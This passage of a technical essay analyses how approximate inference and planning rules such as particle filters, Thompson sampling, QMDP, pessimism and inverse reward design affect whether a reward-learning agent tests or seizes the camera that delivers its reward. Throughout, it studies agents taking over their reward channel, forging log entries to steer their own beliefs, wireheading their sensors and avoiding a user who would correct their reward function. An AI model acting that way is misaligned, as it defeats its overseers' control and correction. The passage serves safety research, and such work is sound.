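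Forced disagreement requires unlabelled cases in which the box and the camera differ, and it ignores the prior. With two members that disagree, the agent gives each hypothesis a credence of 0.5, even if exact inference would have given one of them 0.001. The agent may therefore run a test that an exact agent would not consider worthwhile. But forced disagreement also keeps the world hypothesis in an ensemble whose members would otherwise all have held the signal hypothesis. The agent then tests before it seizes, which may give its operators some warning.

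### How a particle filter drifts

A particle filter also keeps a finite set of hypotheses, called particles, but it updates the set as data arrive. After an observation, the filter weights each particle in proportion to how well it predicted that observation. It then resamples, drawing a new set of the same size from the old one, with higher-weight particles more likely to be copied. This concentrates computation on the hypotheses that predict the data well. Robots commonly use particle filters to estimate their location.

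Suppose 10 of an agent's 100 particles hold the signal hypothesis. Because of the tie, all the particles have the same weight, so each new particle has a 10% chance of being a copy of a signal particle. The new set will contain 10 signal particles on average, with a standard deviation of 3. If it contains 13, the set after that will contain 13 on average. The agent's credence therefore changes at random, without any new evidence, until the number of signal particles reaches 0 or 100. After that it cannot change, because resampling only copies existing particles. Population geneticists call the same process genetic drift, in which a gene variant that makes no difference to survival spreads or dies out by chance.

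King and Forsyth (2000), in *How Does CONDENSATION Behave with a Finite Number of Samples?*, analysed a tie of this kind. Their program tracks a motionless object that appears in the image together with its mirror reflection, and no observation can distinguish the two. The exact posterior probability of each position stays at one half, but the filter always eventually assigns all the probability to one of them.

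The average time this takes follows from a short calculation. Let x be the share of particles that hold the signal hypothesis and T(x) the expected number of rounds until one hypothesis is gone. In one round, x changes by a random amount with a mean of zero and a variance of x(1 − x)/N, where N is the number of particles. T(x) must equal one round plus the average of T at the new share. When N is large, this becomes

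x(1 − x)/(2N) × T″(x) = −1

where T″ is the second derivative, with T(0) = T(1) = 0 because at those points one hypothesis has already gone. The solution is the formula that King and Forsyth give:

T(x) = −2N [x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)]

For x = 0.1, this is about 65 rounds with N = 100 particles and about 650 with N = 1,000. More particles delay the loss in proportion to their number but do not prevent it.

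The signal hypothesis wins in a tenth of cases, because its average share stays at 0.1 from one round to the next and its final share is either 0 or 1. Of many identical agents given the same rewards, nine in ten would become certain of the world hypothesis and one in ten of the signal hypothesis.

### What drift does to testing and seizing

If the card is available from the start, a particle agent at p = 0.1 probes straight away, just as an exact agent does. Drift matters when the agent has to wait, for example if it receives the robot arm it needs to hold up a card only after several hundred rounds. An exact agent would still be at 0.1 and would use the arm to probe. Nearly all the particle agents would by then be certain of one hypothesis or the other, so they would have nothing to test. Most would ignore the arm, and the rest would seize the camera if they could. Some would have seized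 it before the arm arrived, because an agent that can't probe does so once its credence passes 0.84, and 10% to 12% of the particle agents reach that point.

An exact agent that declines an easy and safe probe today will keep declining it, but drift also removes this assurance for a particle agent. At p = 0.05, a particle agent with five signal particles out of 100 starts out working but will use the card once it has seven. If the threshold stays fixed while the filter resamples, the chance of reaching seven before zero is at most 5/7, because resampling doesn't change the average share. Allowing for rounds that jump past seven lowers the chance to roughly 60%. More than half of these agents would therefore eventually test the camera without having learned anything new, while exact inference would have kept them working.

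An operator watching one agent could not easily spot the problem. King and Forsyth point out that a single run looks stable because its particles agree, while separate runs on the same data give very different answers. In one of their simulations, the particles gathered into tight clusters, as though the filter were tracking an object, even though there was no information about where the object was.

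Longer runs make the problem worse. *Safety of particle filters* (2025) shows that standard filters cannot give reliable estimates over an unlimited time, even without a tie. In each round there is a small chance that random movement takes every particle out of a given region, and over enough rounds this is bound to happen. A filter tracking a moving target can recover as its particles spread out again. But a reward hypothesis is fixed, and *Parameter Learning and Change Detection Using a Particle Filter With Accelerated Adaptation* (2018) notes that when the unknowns are fixed, repeated resampling concentrates the particles on the same few points. In one of its examples, only four distinct points were left.

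### Keeping both hypotheses in the filter

The simplest remedy for drift is to resample less often. Many filters resample only when the weights have become unequal, and many use systematic resampling, which spaces its draws evenly so that particles of equal weight are each copied exactly once. When the rival hypotheses are perfectly tied, either method stops the drift.

In a real agent, each particle might combine a hypothesis about the camera with guesses about the weather, the lighting and the effects of the agent's actions. Ordinary rewards would fit some of those guesses better than others, so the weights would become unequal and the filter would resample. If a signal particle happened to have a good guess about the lighting, resampling would make many copies of it, and the signal hypothesis would spread with them. The drift could then be faster than the formula predicts, because a few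 particles would supply most of each new set.

*Ancestry Tree Clustering for Particle Filter Diversity Maintenance* (Vallivaara, Duan and colleagues, 2025) found that these two measures were not enough in a simulation. A robot moved in a square environment with four locations that its sensors could not tell apart. The standard filter used systematic resampling and resampled only when the weights were unequal enough. With 500 or 1,000 particles, it did not keep all four locations over 500 steps in any of 50 runs. With 2,500 particles, it kept them in 30% of runs, while the best methods for protecting diversity did so in 98% to 100%.

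Those methods need a way to decide which particles are different enough to protect. Several use distance on the map. Vallivaara and colleagues instead use ancestry, treating particles as related if they are copies of a recent common ancestor. In a test with data from a person walking round a campus building, the full ancestry method found the right path in all 20 runs, and the standard filter found it in 11. Two of the distance-based methods that had done well in the simulation found it in only 7 and 8. The researchers suspect that distance on a flat map failed to separate opposite walking directions along the same corridor.

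The box raises the same difficulty. A method that judged particles by their predictions of past rewards could not distinguish the two hypotheses, so it would have no basis for protecting either. Ancestry could separate them, since a signal particle and a world particle descend from different members of the original set. A designer who already knew the two hypotheses could do better still by running a separate filter for each and updating the odds between them by Bayes' rule, which would keep p at 0.1.

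King and Forsyth also suggest adding new particles occasionally. Suppose the filter replaces one particle in each round with a fresh draw from the prior. A new signal particle then arrives about once every ten rounds, so the loss is never permanent. Most of these particles die out within a few rounds, but about one in eight leaves enough descendants to bring the number of signal particles to seven, and the agent reaches for the card. An agent that would have settled permanently on the world hypothesis would probably test its camera within a few hundred rounds instead.

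## How the planning rule uses the uncertainty that remains

Even if an agent's inference has correctly kept p at 0.1, the agent may never hold up the card, because that also depends on the rule that turns its credences into an action. With the payoffs used so far, an exact planner probes. The table shows what other common rules do with the same credence.

| Planning rule | Work | Probe | Seize | Choice at p = 0.1 | When it seizes |
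|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (Bayes-adaptive) | 80 | 80.5 | 9.5 | Probe | p above 0.9875 |
| Average, without foreseeing learning | 80 | 79 | 9.5 | Work | p above 0.842 |
| QMDP | 81.48 | 80.5 | 9.5 | Work | p above 0.9975 |
| Worst case | 80 | 79 | 0 | Work | Only at p = 1 |
| Best case | 80 | 94 | 95 | Seize | Any p above 0 |
| Thompson sampling | – | – | – | Usually work, sometimes seize | In a share p of episodes |

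The exact planner is the only one of the six that uses the card at any credence.

### Planning with the average

The simplest rule scores each plan by weighting each hypothesis's reward forecast by its credence and adding the results, then picks the plan with the highest total. Engineers call this certainty-equivalent planning, because the planner treats the average as if it were certain. The planner doesn't account for the possibility that its credences could change, so it never takes an action in order to learn which hypothesis is right.

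*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that maximising expected reward in this way ignores the uncertainty, since it amounts to planning with the mean reward function. For the box, the mean is 0.9 times the displayed number plus 0.1 times the camera's reading. An agent that has kept both hypotheses therefore acts just like the two-weight predictor that had blended them. Some designers still use this approach. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) computes a posterior over what a designer wants and then has the robot plan with the posterior mean.

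An agent that plans with an unchanging average has a single fixed objective. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that optimises one fixed reward for outcomes causes catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what is wanted. Random behavior is safe under the same conditions, because the danger comes from competence. Storing p = 0.1 would not exempt an averaging planner from this result, because the stored uncertainty never affects how it plans.

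### Expecting the truth for free

QMDP is a shortcut for solving partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), problems in which the agent can't see everything that matters. Here the hidden fact is which hypothesis is true. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) credits the method to Littman and colleagues in 1995 and describes its main idea as assuming that all the hidden facts become visible after one step. The planner works out what each action would be worth under each hypothesis if it acted with full knowledge from then on, and averages these values over the hypotheses.

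After one step of work, the agent would have 99 steps left. It could earn 94 by seizing if the signal hypothesis were true, or 79.2 by working if it were false. The values are therefore:

work = 0.8 + 94p + 79.2(1 − p) = 80 + 14.8p

probe = 79 + 15p

seize = 95p

This planner values the probe correctly, at 80.5 for p = 0.1, but rejects it because it expects to get the same information by working for one more step. Ordinary work can't break the tie between the hypotheses, so the agent learns nothing and makes the same calculation at the next step. It keeps postponing the probe until it runs out of steps. A longer horizon doesn't change this, because the planner estimates that waiting one step loses at most 0.2 units of reward, while the card loses 1.

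*Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) calls the assumption crude and the resulting policies inherently suboptimal. This mistake helps the designers of the box, because the agent works until p reaches about 0.9975. But that figure assumes the agent can't reverse a takeover. If the planner believed it could abandon the attempt after one step, starting a takeover would be worth 95p + 79.2(1 − p), and the agent would start one once p passed 0.8.

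*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) gives a more general reason why such planners avoid gathering information. They are built from solutions to fully visible problems, so they never choose an action that would be pointless in all of those problems. An agent that knew the signal hypothesis was true would go straight to the camera, and one that knew it was false would keep working, so neither would need the card.

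### Drawing one hypothesis at a time

An agent using Thompson sampling, which goes back to the 1933 paper on assigning treatments, ignores the card for the same reason. It draws one hypothesis from its posterior and acts as if it were true until the next draw. If it draws once per 100-step episode and p = 0.1, then on average it works in nine episodes out of ten and seizes in the other, without testing first.

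In most problems this randomness does little harm, because each attempt provides evidence and the agent soon stops drawing the wrong hypothesis. Here, an episode of work leaves p at 0.1, so the next draw is just as risky. The chance of at least one seizure in n episodes is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

which is 0.65 for ten episodes and passes 0.99 at the 44th. The first seizure also confirms the signal hypothesis, so the agent goes on seizing if it can. Even at p = 0.01, the chance over 100 episodes is 0.63, although an exact agent that planned one episode at a time would always work at that credence.

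A small ensemble changes these odds. Suppose the agent has five ideal members and draws one at the start of each episode. In 59% of cases, no member holds the signal hypothesis, so the agent never seizes. In the rest, it draws that hypothesis at least a fifth of the time. Averaged over all agents, the chance of a seizure within ten episodes is about 0.37, which is lower than with the exact posterior. But agents with at least one member that holds the hypothesis are more likely to seize than an agent using the exact posterior.

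How often the agent draws a hypothesis also matters. If it draws at every step, it completes a five-step takeover only if it draws the signal hypothesis five times in a row, which has about a 0.09% chance in an episode. But it will almost certainly take a first step towards the camera at some point. If that step disturbs the picture, the agent will have run the test by accident, and the reward that follows can show which hypothesis is right.

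*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives an example much like the card. One of k ordinary actions yields a reward of 1, and a further action yields a smaller reward whose size reveals which ordinary action that is. Thompson sampling never takes the revealing action, because that action is never the best one. It tries the ordinary actions one by one, which takes about 50 attempts on average when k is 100.

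*Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014) proposes a rule that does take such actions. It chooses the action probabilities that minimise the square of the expected shortfall in reward, divided by the expected information gain. Suppose each episode of the box example counts as one choice. At p = 0.1, working earns 1.5 less on average than a fully informed agent would, and yields no information. Probing with the card earns 1 less but settles the question, so the rule always probes. Below p = 1/30 it probes only some of the time, with probability 15p/(1 − 15p), which is about 1.5% of episodes at p = 0.001. With the tie in place, the agent would therefore eventually probe at any credence above zero. *Optimistic Information Directed Sampling* (2024) shows that a more recent variant also takes the revealing action once and then uses what it has learned.

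### When the draws come from an approximate posterior

Phan and colleagues, who placed the two KL directions on one scale, study Thompson sampling when the agent samples from an approximate posterior. They use the k-armed bandit, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among k actions, called arms, each with an unknown average reward. They measure regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm. The average loss per step shrinks toward zero if regret grows sublinearly with the number of steps, but not if it grows linearly.

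They measure the error of an approximation q by its alpha-divergence from the posterior π:

D_α = [1 − ∫ π^α q^(1−α)] / [α(1 − α)]

The α-divergence approaches the reverse KL divergence as α approaches 0 and the forward KL divergence as α approaches 1. Keeping the error below some small constant ε at every step provably does not guarantee sublinear regret.

The first theorem covers α above 0, which includes forward KL. However small ε is, an approximation can stay within it and still make the agent choose the worse of two arms with a constant probability at every step. In the theorem's construction for forward KL, this probability is at least 1 − e^(−ε), or 9.5% when ε is 0.1. The approximation makes the agent explore too much, and more data doesn't fix this. The same construction applied to the box can raise a credence of 0.01 to 0.10 with a forward KL below 0.1. A Thompson sampler would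 then seize in ten times as many episodes, even though its inference looked accurate.

The second theorem covers α below 1, which includes reverse KL, and concerns exploring too little. Arm 1 is better, but the approximation gives that possibility no weight, so the agent always chooses arm 2. The theorem requires that, under the prior, arm 2's average reward be independent of the difference between the arms. The agent can then learn exactly how good arm 2 is without learning anything about which arm is better. The exact posterior probability that arm 2 is better therefore stays at its prior value, z, and the approximation error stays constant too. Under reverse KL, that error is ln(1/z).

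The box meets this condition, with working as arm 2 and seizing as arm 1. Working brings 80 under either hypothesis, so its rewards don't show whether seizing would bring 95 or 0. With z = 0.9, the error is 0.105 nats, the same as for the variational fit that dropped the signal hypothesis, and it stays the same however many episodes pass. Phan and colleagues count such an agent as a failure because it loses reward forever. The agent loses 15 units an episode in the reward that arrives through the camera, but its designers would call it a success if they measured the number on the box.

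To illustrate both faults, the paper simulates two arms with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5. The prior ranks them the wrong way round, with means of 0.1 and 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for each. One approximation makes the posterior 4.5 times as wide, and another shrinks it to 0.3 times its width. Averaged over 1,000 runs of 100 steps, both approximations led to more regret than exact Thompson sampling. With the wider posterior, the agent kept trying the worse arm after it had enough evidence to stop. With the narrower one, it mostly settled on the worse arm.

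### How forced exploration could bring the probe back

In the third theorem, the agent makes up for exploring too little by choosing an arm at random with a small probability at each step. Otherwise, it follows its approximation. The probability must shrink towards zero, but slowly enough (1/t at step t, for example) that the agent tries every arm infinitely often. For α of 0 or less and standard kinds of reward, regret is then sublinear even if ε is very large. The random choices make the exact posterior settle on the best arm. An approximation with a bounded reverse KL must then settle there too, because reverse KL grows without limit if the approximation keeps weight where the posterior has almost none.

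A larger simulation, with 50 arms, correlated prior averages and 3,000 steps, supports this. Forcing a random choice with probability 50/t at step t reduced the regret of both mean-field inference and an ensemble of five models. Both approximations also chose much better when exact Thompson sampling gathered the data for them. When the approximations gathered the data, exact sampling did about as badly as they did. This suggests that the approximations did badly mainly because of the data they never collected, which is also how a collapsed posterior fails with the box.

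The paper is inconsistent about which KL divergence the mean-field method minimises in this simulation. Its text puts the posterior first, which would be forward KL, but the formula it uses gives the minimum of reverse KL. For two averages with standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, forward KL would keep both standard deviations at 1, whereas the paper's formula reduces them to 0.6. The simulation therefore tested reverse KL, the version that explores too little, as the paper's background section and results both imply.

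Suppose a variational fit has dropped the signal hypothesis, to which exact inference would give a credence of 0.1. The agent's designers add forced exploration, so that in 3% of episodes it picks at random among working, probing and seizing. It then has a 2% chance per episode of probing or seizing, either of which would break the tie, and will more likely than not have done so by the 35th episode. The first such action is equally likely to be a probe with the card or an untested seizure. As with an accidental reflection on the lens, the signal hypothesis returns reliably only if the agent refits to its whole record. In Phan and colleagues' theorems, the exact posterior is always there for the approximation to follow.

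If the agent chose among small movements, random choices would be less likely to produce a test, because holding up a card takes many movements in the right order. Outside a bandit problem, designers may also have reason to avoid forced exploration, because they can't assume that the agent will always get another try. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that, under an assumption about the true environment, an agent guaranteed to approach optimal behavior in every computable environment will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated. Such an agent tries everything, so sooner or later it tries something it can't recover from.

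Later work on bandits suggests controlling the approximation more tightly. *Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error* (2022) confirms that regret can still be linear in the worst case, though not necessarily on average, when the KL divergence is bounded in only one direction. It also shows that bounding the divergence in both directions makes sublinear regret achievable. *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2024) likewise assumes two bounded divergences, for bandits whose arms share information.

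In the box example, such a bound would prevent the approximation from dropping the signal hypothesis. If exact inference gives that hypothesis a credence of 0.1 and forward KL must stay below 0.1, the approximation has to give it at least 0.017. A Thompson sampler would then probably take over the camera within 42 episodes, so in this case guaranteeing that the agent does well by its own reward nearly guarantees the takeover.

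### Optimism and pessimism

An optimistic planner judges each action by its best plausible result. If it considers both hypotheses plausible, it values seizing at 95 and probing at 94, so it seizes without testing. Many bandit methods use a milder version that ranks actions by a high quantile of their possible values. At the 95% quantile, seizing counts as 95 if p is above 0.05 and as 0 if p is lower, so this agent seizes when p is 0.1 but works when p is 0.04. Optimism is useful in bandits because trying a disappointing arm uses up only one pull. With the camera, it leads the agent to seize at p = 0.1, even though the agent believes it has a 90% chance of earning nothing.

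Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent reverses this rule and is designed to break the assumption that an advanced agent plans rationally about what to learn. The agent ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. If only the two reward hypotheses exist, the agent works whenever p is at most β. A 95% pessimistic agent therefore works at p = 0.1 and at p = 0.9, but at p = 0.97 it considers only the signal hypothesis and seizes without testing, whereas an exact agent would still probe.

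Pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new, so it needs another way to learn. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* gives it a mentor, such as a human, who sometimes acts on its behalf. At each step, the agent draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its posterior and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It hands over control if the result exceeds its own pessimistic estimate by more than a random margin, or if its pessimistic estimate is zero. The agent therefore learns what a card does only if the mentor holds one up.

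Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that it asks for help less and less. It can also do better than the mentor. In their example, heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

Their main safety result concerns any event E, within a broad class, that has never happened. The chance that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

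1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the prior probability of the true model and c compares it with the prior probability of a "trap" model. The trap model matches the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Since E has never happened, both models fit all the data equally well, so no evidence can change the odds between them. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps the trap model in mind and gives any plan that causes E a worst-case value of zero. It then either chooses something else or defers to the mentor. The designers never have to describe E.

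So the guarantee depends on a tie much like the one that causes the trouble with the box. The guarantee could also hold after the mentor uses the card to show the agent that reward follows the camera. The world hypothesis would then be very improbable, but nothing would yet have ruled out the possibility that taking over the camera brings zero reward forever. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would take that possibility into account and leave the camera alone.

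The required pessimism can be extreme. If the true model has a probability of 0.5 and the trap model needs 10 more bits to describe, β must be about 0.999995 to keep the bound on failure at 1%. Approximate inference makes that bound harder to keep, because the methods that lose the signal hypothesis would also lose trap models. An ensemble of ideal draws would need about 6,000 members for a 95% chance of including the trap model. Losing a tied hypothesis usually means that an ordinary planner at p = 0.1 keeps working, but it can remove a pessimistic planner's only reason to hold back.

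Cohen and Hutter accept intractability in exchange for the guarantee and hope that tractable approximations will preserve it. Their performance results hold only in the limit, and they note earlier experimental evidence that very extreme pessimism did more harm than good. They argue only informally that the agent would do much better than a human mentor in practice. Cohen developed the theory further in an Oxford thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*. On Hear This Idea, Cohen said such agents were tricky to build in practice because it was hard to run their world models efficiently and still get a good assessment of the agent's situation.

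### Caution about what the designers meant

Inverse reward design applies pessimism to the designers' intentions. Instead of taking the reward function that a designer wrote as the goal, the robot treats it as evidence about the one the designer had in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it produces good behavior in the training environment:

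P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(λ × true value of the resulting behavior in training)

where λ measures how good the designer is at the job. By Bayes' rule, the robot can then work out which true rewards are likely. If two reward functions would have produced the same behavior in training, the designer could have meant either one, whichever they happened to write.

The experiments used grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps contained dirt and grass, and the test maps were also 5% lava, which the designer had not considered. A robot that took its reward literally might drive straight through the lava. The cautious robot computed a posterior over rewards, sampled from it and planned for the worst of the samples. Since nothing in training showed whether lava was bad, some of the samples penalised it, and the robot went round. This worked well when the robot could detect terrain types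 directly, and also when it had only 50 raw measurements per square. It worked less well when the designer's reward depended on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target.

Another version of the test closely resembles the box. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, some squares registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The cautious robot couldn't tell which sensor the designer meant to rely on, so it went to a target that registered on both. Similarly, an agent that planned for the worse of the box's number and the camera's reading would gain nothing by showing the camera a 1 while the box displayed 0. It would try to raise the number on the box and keep the camera's view clear.

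The Lavaland robot has a different aim from the agent in Cohen and colleagues' argument. That agent tries to predict the reward it will receive, and putting a card in front of the camera can show it that this reward follows what the camera sees. The robot tries to satisfy the designer's intention, and the card reveals nothing about that. The robot's protection therefore comes partly from its different goal and only partly from cautious planning. Cohen and colleagues discuss both risk aversion and inverse reinforcement learning as possible ways to avoid the problem, and raise concerns about each.

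Worst-case planning also depends on what the agent compares its results with. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that shifting the zero point of the measurements could change the robot's choice, so they tried several reference points. The behavior the robot would have shown in training worked best in their tests. In the box example, this means comparing each option with ordinary work. Working then scores 0 under both hypotheses, the probe scores −1 at worst and seizing scores −80 at worst, so the agent chooses to work.

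They also tried comparing each plan with the best one available under the same reward function. In the box example, this makes the agent probe. Working falls 15 short of the best option if the signal hypothesis is true, and seizing falls 80 short if the world hypothesis is true, while probing falls at most 1 short in either case. An engineer could therefore turn a cautious agent that leaves the camera alone into one that tests it by changing only the reference point. The result would be the same for any credence in either hypothesis strictly between 0 and 1.

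The robots did better when they took the worst case separately at each step than over a whole route. The researchers suspect that this was because the approximate inference gave the robots only a limited number of samples. Suppose a robot has 20 samples, and each has an independent one in ten chance of penalising any particular unfamiliar terrain. There is an 88% chance that at least one sample penalises a given terrain, but only a 2% chance that at least one sample penalises all of three given terrains.

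This caution also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer further questions would help. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) followed up on this idea, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines such questions with cautious planning. In the box example, an agent could ask whether a reward obtained with a card counts, and learn something about its designers' wishes without touching the camera. The answer would still reach the agent through some channel, so the agent would also need a reason to care about what the designers meant by it.

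## When faulty updating gives the agent a reason to steer what it learns

An agent that learns about its goal through a channel it can affect might try to choose what it learns. An exact Bayesian agent gains nothing by pushing its beliefs in a chosen direction, because its average future credence always equals its present one. At p = 0.1, it expects the card to raise its credence to 1 with probability 0.1 and to lower it to 0 with probability 0.9:

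0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1

Conservation of expected evidence says that, for any observation, an agent's expected credence in a hypothesis afterwards equals its credence before. This holds because the chance of a result times the credence after it is the chance that the result occurs and the hypothesis is true, and these products add up over all the results to the original credence. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of looking for milk. Deciding to open the fridge shouldn't tell you whether there is milk inside, although seeing the milk should.

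An approximate updater can break the equality. Suppose the agent won't see any rewards until its 100 steps are over, so a card would give it no information. It can read a maintenance log that names either the box or the camera as the source of reward and is right 90% of the time. At p = 0.1, the log names the camera with probability 0.18, which should raise the credence to 0.5. If the log names the box, the credence should fall to about 0.012. The probability-weighted average of these two credences is 0.1, the same as the starting credence.

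Suppose the log contains two copies of the same entry, and the agent's updater treats them as independent reports. If they name the camera, the agent's credence in the signal hypothesis rises to 0.9 instead of 0.5, and if they name the box, it falls to about 0.001. Its average credence after reading is 0.163, so the agent can expect to become more confident in the hypothesis just by reading the log.

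### Two ways to score a plan

Whether this gives the agent a reason to read the log depends on how it scores its plans. A present-belief agent scores them using its current beliefs about the reward it will get. A later-belief agent scores each outcome by the reward function it will believe in by then. With exact updating, both agents give every plan the same score, because the later scores average out to the present one.

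The two agents disagree about whether to read the duplicated log. Both know that at a credence of 0.9 they will seize the camera, because seizing it would then appear to be worth 85.5, compared with 80 for working. The present-belief agent knows that the correct credence would be only 0.5, which makes seizing worth 47.5. Reading the log therefore lowers its expected reward from 80 to about 74, and it would give up to 5.85 units to avoid reading it. The later-belief agent values reading the log at about 81 and would give up almost 1 unit to read it.

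If the agents can also write in the log, and the updater ignores who wrote each entry, the gap widens. Two forged entries naming the camera are certain to raise the credence to 0.9. The later-belief agent scores forging and then seizing at 85.5, before subtracting any reward it gives up by forging, while the present-belief agent scores the same plan at 9.5. If someone offered an honest test for 1 unit of reward, the later-belief agent would score it at 80.5 and would rather forge. In the box example, the forged belief happens to be true, so the rewards would eventually confirm it.

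In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) draw a similar distinction for agents with a separate reward predictor, a component that learns from human data what to reward. A "dynamic" reward function scores a plan using the predictor as it will be after training on future data, while a "stationary" one uses the predictor trained only on the data so far. They think model-free agents, which learn the value of actions without an explicit model of the world, most resemble agents with a dynamic reward function. An agent with a stationary reward function has no direct reason to corrupt its future data, but it also has no reason to learn more about its goal.

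The agent in Cohen and colleagues' argument predicts the reward it will actually receive, so it is a present-belief agent. Faulty updating gives it a reason to protect its beliefs, which could also cause trouble. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a small simulated world in which an agent should collect diamonds but starts with a reward function that favours rocks. Visiting the user would correct the reward function. An agent that judges plans by its current reward function and accounts for later changes to it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If the agent instead plans as though its current reward function will govern all its later choices, it has no reason to avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds. The same reasoning applies to an agent's model of the world when its rewards depend on its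 beliefs, so such an agent may try to stop anyone from retraining that model.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) work out when a later-belief agent has no reason to steer its learning process. They define a learning process as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions after each complete history of actions and observations. The agent then maximises the expected reward under whichever function it ends up with.

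A process is uninfluenceable if it only learns facts about the environment, so that

P(reward function | history) = sum over environments of P(reward function | environment) × P(environment | history)

The agent's actions can reveal which environment it is in, but they can't change which reward function goes with that environment. Unriggability is a weaker property that applies conservation of expected evidence to goals. It requires only that the average reward function the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever policy it follows.

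The main example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer. Being a banker brings a reward of 10, and being a doctor brings 1. If the parents are sure to agree, asking either of them reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, but the child's choice of whom to ask can still determine the career because the parents may disagree. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask.

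Suppose asking the mother also carries a penalty of 1 under either reward function. The child still asks her and gets 9, compared with 1 for asking the father, even though asking her is worse under both the banker and the doctor reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice. They also prove that for any riggable process, some change to which reward functions its answers stand for will lead the agent to make one.

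Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Conversely, if the set of possible environments is rich enough, every unriggable process provably has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history, and the two lead to the same optimal behavior. An unriggable process can still be unsafe. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each reward function remains equally likely, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

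Exact Bayesian learning about a fixed fact is uninfluenceable. Approximation generally destroys that property because the agent's credence is no longer the correct average over environments. Approximation often destroys unriggability too. With the duplicated log, for example, the expected final credence is 0.1 if the agent ignores the log and 0.163 if the agent reads it.

Some approximations lose only the stronger property. Particle drift can move a credence of 0.1 to 0 or 1 without any evidence, while keeping the average at 0.1. A later-belief agent would score this false certainty at 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 80 = 81.5, the same as a free, accurate test. The agent would therefore have a reason to let its beliefs drift, even though it couldn't choose the direction.

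An agent can also steer what it learns by avoiding information. Armstrong and colleagues simulated the career example on a small grid, using agents that learned by trial and error. One agent was certain that both parents would say "doctor". Until it asked, though, its learning process gave each career a probability of one half, so it went straight to the banker's money without asking. It scored itself at 4.9, but its reward by the doctor's standard was −0.1. An agent like this might avoid a card because the card would settle the question, which is the same reason the agent in Cohen and colleagues' argument would use one.

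### Learning a utility function from reward

Everitt and Hutter (2016) try to remove the incentive to steer by restricting which actions the agent may take. In value reinforcement learning, the agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function, which measures how good each state of the world is. A human or a program judges the state and sends a reward, but the agent may have altered its sensor, so the reward it observes can differ from the one sent. They use the term "wireheading" for altering the sensor to get more reward.

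The agent has two forecasts for each state s. B(r | s) is the probability that it will observe reward r, and C(r | s) is the probability that the state's true utility is r. The second forecast follows from C(u), the agent's credence in utility function u. The consistency condition requires B(r | s) = C(r | s) wherever the sensor is working normally. The agent may then take only those actions for which the two forecasts match in every state that might result. If the agent disables its sensor so that the sensor always reads 1, B makes r = 1 nearly certain while C usually does not, so the rule forbids the action, and the designers don't need a list of forbidden actions.

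The proof is short. After observing r, the agent's credence in u is C(u) × C(r | s, u) / C(r | s). Averaging this over the rewards it expects to see means multiplying by B(r | s) and adding up. If B equals C, they cancel and leave C(u), so no permitted action can shift the average belief. The value of an action becomes

V(a) = sum over s and u of B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

in which the observed reward no longer appears. The agent can still learn from reward, but it has no incentive to alter the signal.

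In the paper's example, an agent gives probability 2/3 to a utility function under which losing at chess is worth −1 and 1/3 to one under which losing is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. Without the restriction, the agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report 1. The report convinces it that losing was good, and it scores the plan at 1. With the restriction, losing has an expected value of −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

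Everitt and Hutter leave open how sensitive the result is to B and C matching only roughly. For a single action, a bound follows from their formulas. Let D be half the sum of the absolute differences between B(r | s) and C(r | s), taken in the state where it is largest. Altering the signal can then raise an action's score by at most

D × (highest possible reward − lowest possible reward)

In the chess example, rewards range from −1 to 1, so the score for losing can rise from −1/3 to −1/3 + 2D. The agent loses on purpose only if D exceeds 1/6. The result therefore weakens gradually, and a small mismatch matters only when the honest options are close in value.

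A designer would have to allow some mismatch, because two learned forecasts will almost never match exactly and a strict rule could forbid every action. The planner then has a reason to use all of the allowed mismatch. The theorem covers one action and one reward, but the shifts can add up over many steps. If each step may raise the expected credence by 0.01, an agent could raise it from 0.1 to 0.9 in 80 steps.

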